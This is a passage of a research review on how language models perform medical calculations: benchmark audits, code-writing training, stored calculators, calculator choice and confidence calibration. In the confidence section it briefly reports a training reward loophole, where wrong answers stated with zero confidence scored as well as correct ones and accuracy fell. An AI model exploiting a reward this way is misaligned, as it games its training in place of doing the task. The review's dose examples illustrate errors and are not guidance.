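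A useful check needs information that doesn't depend on the recorded weight. For example, 39.7 kg is ordinary for a twelve-year-old but not for a five-year-old, so a program that knows the child's age can ask the parent to confirm an unusual weight. The extraction step can also copy "39.7 lb" exactly as written and leave the conversion to the code.

### Checking the inputs

*LabFactory* (2026) describes a medical calculation system in which a language model picks one of 55 calculators and extracts the inputs, with supporting evidence, from the patient's note. If the inputs fail a unit or plausibility check, the model has to extract them again.

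*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such checks help. Its system checks that every input is present, with the right type, an allowed value and the right unit, and then compares the inputs with the note. Without these steps, the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 59.5% to 53.4% on cases that needed several calculators. On cases where one calculator needs another's result, it fell from 75.8% to 64.5%, but there were only 62 of these, so the difference is seven cases.

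A check of units can't catch a weight that the model has already written down as "39.7 kg", since kilograms are what the calculator expects. Only the comparison with the note could reveal that error. The paper lists 130 unit-conversion errors that remained in the full system, out of about 2,100 errors in all. (It also says that the researchers examined 50 error cases by hand, so it is unclear how they obtained the larger counts.)

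The system made more errors on calculators with more inputs. It got 69% of results right for calculators with up to three inputs and 43% for those with more than seven.

The last step of the pipeline has the least evidence. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark supplies all the information at once, so it can't test whether a system would ask for a missing weight. DoseBench did test whether models notice missing facts, and most did this worse when given the drug facts.

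### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

In March 2026, Krohn-Grimberghe published an audit of MedCalc-Bench, the test of 55 medical calculators. He compared each calculator's code with its clinical source and reports more than 20 faults, though his table lists only 20. He also measured how a model performs when it no longer has to remember the formula.

| Type of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or logic | 9 | A factor of 0.13 instead of 2.4 for converting fentanyl patches |
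| Programming | 5 | A misspelling of "liver disease" that removed those points from every patient's score |
| Threshold | 3 | 4 points instead of 6 at the boundary of a blood test |
| Precision or rounding | 3 | Rounding too early when converting steroid doses |

The fentanyl factor was one-eighteenth of the correct value. Several faults also affected the benchmark's reference answers, so a model could lose points for a correct calculation.

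In the main experiment, Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's specification to the prompt, including the formula or scoring rules and the expected units. He calls this open-book prompting. He tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on all 1,100 questions in a corrected version of the benchmark, and the newer GLM-4.7 on 275 of them.

| Prompt | GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
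| Question only | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| With the specification | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| With the specification and step-by-step guidance | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The formula accounts for nearly all of the improvement, since the added guidance made almost no difference.

To estimate the highest attainable score, he gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to GPT-5.2-Thinking, which had search and tools. It answered 140 of them correctly. Adding these to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 94.7%. Of the other 58, he attributed 19 to faults in the benchmark and judged 10 ambiguous. Counting those 29 as correct gives 97.4%. Both estimates assume that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also solve everything the weaker model solved, which he didn't test.

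Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly measures recall of formulas and precise arithmetic, not clinical reasoning. He attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recall, 5–13 to arithmetic, and 3–5 to extracting the inputs. He argues that doctors don't memorize these formulas, so the test should supply them and score extraction separately.

The 30 points attributed to recall are well supported, but some calculators exist in several versions, and the specification shows which one the benchmark uses. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing that version rather than from being given a formula the model couldn't recall. The figure for arithmetic is less well supported because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and GPT-5.2-Thinking, which may also be better at reading patient notes.

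The study's single author relied heavily on language models for the audit and the code. Both GLM models could run Python, but he didn't record how often they did. GLM-4.6V may have used it without being told to, which would explain why it scored 51.9% on the plain questions while its successor, GLM-4.7, scored 36.0%. GLM-4.7's score is close to the best published score for direct prompting, 34.8%, so GLM-4.6V's is probably too high for a baseline without tools.

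A formula helps most when a question names the calculation and contains all the inputs. Drug facts helped much less in DoseBench, where models had to work out which limits applied.

### Training a model to write the calculation as code

Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, trained small models to answer each question with a short program. The program contains the formula and the values from the patient's note, and running it prints the result with its unit. The model writes the whole program in one pass and does not receive the result.

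The researchers rewrote 9,766 MedCalc-Bench training examples as programs and tested the models on 1,048 questions.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a worked example | 27.1% | 16.1% |
| Trained to state the answer | 33.4% | 37.3% |
| Trained to write code | 54.4% | 57.9% |
| With further training on its own errors | 55.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 scored 52.9% when it wrote code after seeing one example, so a trained model of 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed it.

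The further training used about 1,500 pairs of programs, each with a wrong one from the model and the correct version. Some pairs differ by a single coefficient. The method gives more weight to pairs that the model finds hard to tell apart:

weight = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two programs. If one program is 1.5 times as probable as the other, the weight is 0.8. If it is nine times as probable, the weight is 0.2.

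On dosage questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 42.5% to 65.0%, a gain of nine questions if the test has 40, as the original did. Mistral's accuracy on these questions didn't improve. The number of programs with minor errors, such as a wrong coefficient or extracted value, fell from 360 to 312, while the number that had a missing or unnecessary step, or failed to run, rose from 87 to 144. The total number of faulty programs therefore rose slightly, and the paper doesn't reconcile this with the small rise in accuracy.

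Code helped much less when the model had to judge a patient's condition. After all the training, Llama got 72% of the equation-based questions right but only 26% of those that required adding up points for clinical findings.

One of the paper's printed examples shows why running the code isn't enough to ensure a correct answer. The note describes a 73-year-old white man, but the program uses an age of 49 and a coefficient for Black patients. As printed, the program would return a kidney function of about 6.3, while the paper gives the result as 49.677. This may be an editing mistake, but a real program with another patient's values would also run without an error.

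Ming and colleagues also created synthetic intensive-care records in which the model had to count measurements above or below a threshold. Training Llama to write code raised its counting accuracy from 75.1% to 97.6%. Qwen2.5 7B got 97.0% of the counts right but extracted only 59.4% of the relevant records correctly. A correct count is therefore weak evidence that the model read the records properly.

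The models may also fail on a new or revised rule, because their formulas come from the training data. The researchers didn't test incomplete or conflicting records.

### Building each calculator once

A model with only a code interpreter has to supply the formula and write a new program for every patient, and each new program is another chance of error. A tested calculator avoids this. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* found that ChatGPT gave wrong answers in a third of 212 trials across 48 tasks, then compared three remedies: retrieved reference text, a code interpreter and a calculator built for each task. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the task-specific calculators did best. They cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for Llama and from 64% to 4.8% for GPT.

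Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, combined lookup with reusable calculators. Their system searches the web for a calculator's rules and organizes them into a specification, which GPT-5.5 turns into a Python function. The system runs the function on eight training examples with known answers, and GPT-5.5 can repair it up to four times. For each new patient, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B extracts only the inputs, guided by a list of required fields and three examples, and the stored function calculates the result.

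In October 2026 they reported an accuracy of 86.7% on the same 1,100 questions that Krohn-Grimberghe used. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the system.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% |
| Extraction model without fine-tuning | 83.7% |
| No field list or examples for extraction | 79.2% |
| Functions written without web lookup or repair | 73.3% |
| No functions; the fine-tuned model answers directly | 69.5% |

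Even GPT-5.5 wrote much worse calculators from memory than from retrieved rules, although the test doesn't separate the effect of lookup from the effect of repair.

The full system is hardly better than simpler ones. GLM-4.7 reached 85.5% on a subset of the questions with the formula in its prompt, and Zhong and colleagues cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python. They acknowledge that the difference between their system and Claude isn't statistically significant. But their system has a practical advantage, because a small model that a hospital can run itself handles the patient's data.

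The extraction model got 97.5% of individual inputs right, but the calculators need six inputs on average. If errors were independent, all six would be right only 86% of the time.

Of the 146 wrong answers, the researchers attributed 80 to extraction and 66 to the functions. The split is approximate, because the functions failed on only 56 questions when given the correct inputs. In one extraction error, the model didn't infer high cholesterol from a note that the patient took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, so the patient's heart-risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

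The clearest faulty function converted a dose of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated the drug as cortisone:

162.935 mg × 0.75 / 25 = 4.89 mg.

The usual equivalence uses 20 instead of 25, which gives 6.11 mg, so the function's answer was 20% too low. The function would repeat this error for every patient on hydrocortisone. The benchmark's own answer, 6.029 mg, appears to come from rounding 0.75/20 to 0.037, the kind of early rounding that Krohn-Grimberghe found in this calculator.

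Eight random examples can't test every branch of a calculator. They also come from the benchmark, so a repair may fit the function to the benchmark's conventions instead of the clinical rule. The researchers tested the method only on questions that used the same 55 calculators.

Under its instructions, the system records a measurement missing from the note as missing, but it records a yes-or-no finding that the note doesn't mention as absent. This may be reasonable for a hospital record, where staff often note only what they find. If a chatbot did the same when someone asked about a dose, it would assume that they have no liver disease because they didn't mention it.

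Larger collections of calculators need checking too. *AgentMD* used a language model to build more than 2,000 calculators from research abstracts. In a sample of 100, the calculators passed 91.6% of their tests.

### Choosing the right calculator

MedCalc-Bench questions name the quantity to calculate. A doctor might instead describe a patient and ask how serious the risk is, in which case the model must also choose the calculator.

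Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested the choice of calculator separately. They took published case reports in which doctors had used one of 35 popular calculators, cut each report off before the calculator appeared, and asked which one would be most useful. The test had 1,009 questions, each with five options, including "none of the above".

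OpenAI's o1, the best of nine models, chose the right calculator 75.4% of the time. On a subset of 100 questions it scored 66%, while a medical student and a first-year resident averaged 79.5%. One of them scored 90% and the other 69%, so the comparison depends heavily on who takes the test. Not knowing the calculators rarely caused the best models' errors. More often they misunderstood the case, for example by assuming that a patient who had already received a score didn't need it again.

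The questions were easier than real practice in one way, because the researchers never offered two similar calculators together. But some choices marked wrong may have been reasonable, since more than one calculator can suit a patient.

Newer models also have trouble without a list of options. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 loosely worded clinical tasks, each requiring several calculations. The models could query a database of patient records, search the web and run Python.

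| Model | Right calculators chosen | Correct results | Python runs per task | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 33.9% | 3.93 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 26.7% | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 26.5% | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most models hardly used the tools available to them. GPT-5 ran Python about once every 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 looked up a rule about once every 12. Training a model with 4 billion parameters to search, query and calculate at every step raised its share of correct results from 3.1% to 15.0%, still less than half that of Claude Opus 4.5. Frequent tool use evidently can't make up for choosing the wrong calculator or retrieving the wrong data.

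Zhao and colleagues' results show the same difficulty. Their system scored 99.6% on selection (an average of precision and recall) when the question named the calculator, but 60.0% when the case needed several calculators that weren't named. A competing system that retrieves formulas by name scored zero on every measure when one calculator depended on another, because it couldn't find a valid tool.

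### Confidence after using a tool

A calculator makes a figure look more certain. Listeners tend to trust precise figures, but the decimal place in "595.5 mg" reflects only the precision of the multiplication. As with written reasoning, the token probabilities of the final figure also reveal little, because the uncertainty is in the earlier steps, where the model chose the rule and recorded the weight.

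Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the confidence Qwen2.5-3B stated with and without tools. They tested the model without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning on tool use. The tools were search for factual questions and Python for maths. To isolate the effect of tool use on confidence, they averaged the stated confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three conditions.

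| Test and tool | Accuracy: no tool / prompted / trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool / prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% / 34.3% / 43.1% | 87.9% / 90.1% / 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% / 22.4% / 27.4% | 85.9% / 91.1% / 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% / 4.4% / 18.2% | 96.8% / 91.5% / 86.8% |
| MATH-500, code | 63.4% / 48.6% / 77.0% | 97.1% / 91.3% / 89.0% |

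Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less so. Xuan and colleagues think feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, while a search almost always returns something, and the model treats any results as support for its answer.

But confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 28 points with search, far more than confidence did, so the overall gap between the two probably shrank. On MATH-500, when the model was only prompted to use code, its confidence when wrong fell by 6 points but its accuracy fell by 15, so it probably became more overconfident overall.

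Calibration also depends on the quality of the tool. On a verified set of SimpleQA questions, the trained model had an expected calibration error of 0.610 when it searched an old copy of Wikipedia and 0.213 when it searched the live web. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 76%, which explains most of the improvement in calibration.

The researchers also rewarded calibrated confidence during training. A simple Brier-score reward has a loophole, because a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns as much as a correct one with 0% confidence. With that reward, accuracy on Natural Questions dropped to 22.3%. Their alternative keeps the two apart. If q is the stated confidence, the reward is

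1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a correct answer,

−β₂q² for a wrong one.

Every correct answer now earns at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. This scoring lowered the calibration error with the old Wikipedia from 0.610 to 0.192 without reducing accuracy. Honest confidence earns the most only if β₁ and β₂ are equal.

A model's confidence in its own code may also help decide when to rely on the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) set a threshold for this confidence in maths problems. Accuracy fell both when the threshold was so low that the model always accepted the tool's output and when it was so high that the model ignored the tool.

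These measurements all come from small models or from trivia and maths. None covers doses or other quantities calculated from a user's own details, where feedback from code may be much less helpful, because code that multiplies 39.7 by 15 runs without an error message even if one of those numbers is wrong. A more informative test would record the model's confidence in the rule, in each input and in the final figure separately, and compare each with how often it was right.

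### The argument for separate quantitative models

Some researchers think that adding tools to language models is the wrong approach. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that important numerical decisions need a different kind of system, which they call a Large Quantitative Model. It would learn directly from an organization's tables and measurements, with a language model serving only as the interface. They require four properties:

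- Fidelity means that the data still contain the answer to the question.
- Reproducibility means that the same input always gives the same output.
- Lineage means that a user can trace each figure back to the records behind it.
- Calibration, in their definition, also requires the system to decline to answer when it has too little evidence.

Their argument about fidelity is mathematical. If a description leaves η bits of uncertainty about which of m possible answers is right, then any model that sees only the description has an error rate of at least

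(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1).

For example, suppose a note omits a patient's weight and 64 values are equally likely. Then η is 6 bits, and every model must be wrong at least 84% of the time. (The true minimum is 98%, since a guess is right one time in 64.) A larger model can't do better, because the note doesn't contain the information needed to determine the weight.

The result is correct but matters little for the dose of a common drug, because the dosing rule is already written on a label and the patient's weight fits in a sentence. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that language models can be useful for small, self-contained problems when the data is in the prompt. Their stronger examples are an insurer's claims history and the traffic on a large computer network, which don't fit in a prompt and would lose most of their detail if summarized.

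One reply is that tools can give a language model the same properties. A stored calculator returns the same result for the same inputs, and a system like Zhong and colleagues' records the rule, the inputs and the calculation. Vandeventer and colleagues call this the strongest current objection and largely agree with it. They argue that when a calculator does the arithmetic and a database supplies the facts, the tool is doing the reasoning, and they recommend this design. They object mainly to code that the language model writes anew for each question, because it may differ between runs.

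That distinction is useful, but it doesn't require a new class of model. A tested calculator gives reproducible results, but it also repeats the hydrocortisone error every time. If the user types the weight into a chat, both designs still depend on a language model to extract it. Calibration also needs separate work, such as conformal intervals, and Vandeventer and colleagues would use the same methods.

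Their evidence for the larger proposal is limited. The one deployed test they report in full comes from network security, where a separate model chose the action and a language model wrote the explanation. The system identified intrusions with 91% precision and 87% recall, but they say it doesn't fully meet their definition. One of the three authors also worked on it, and all three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, which develops the kind of system they recommend.
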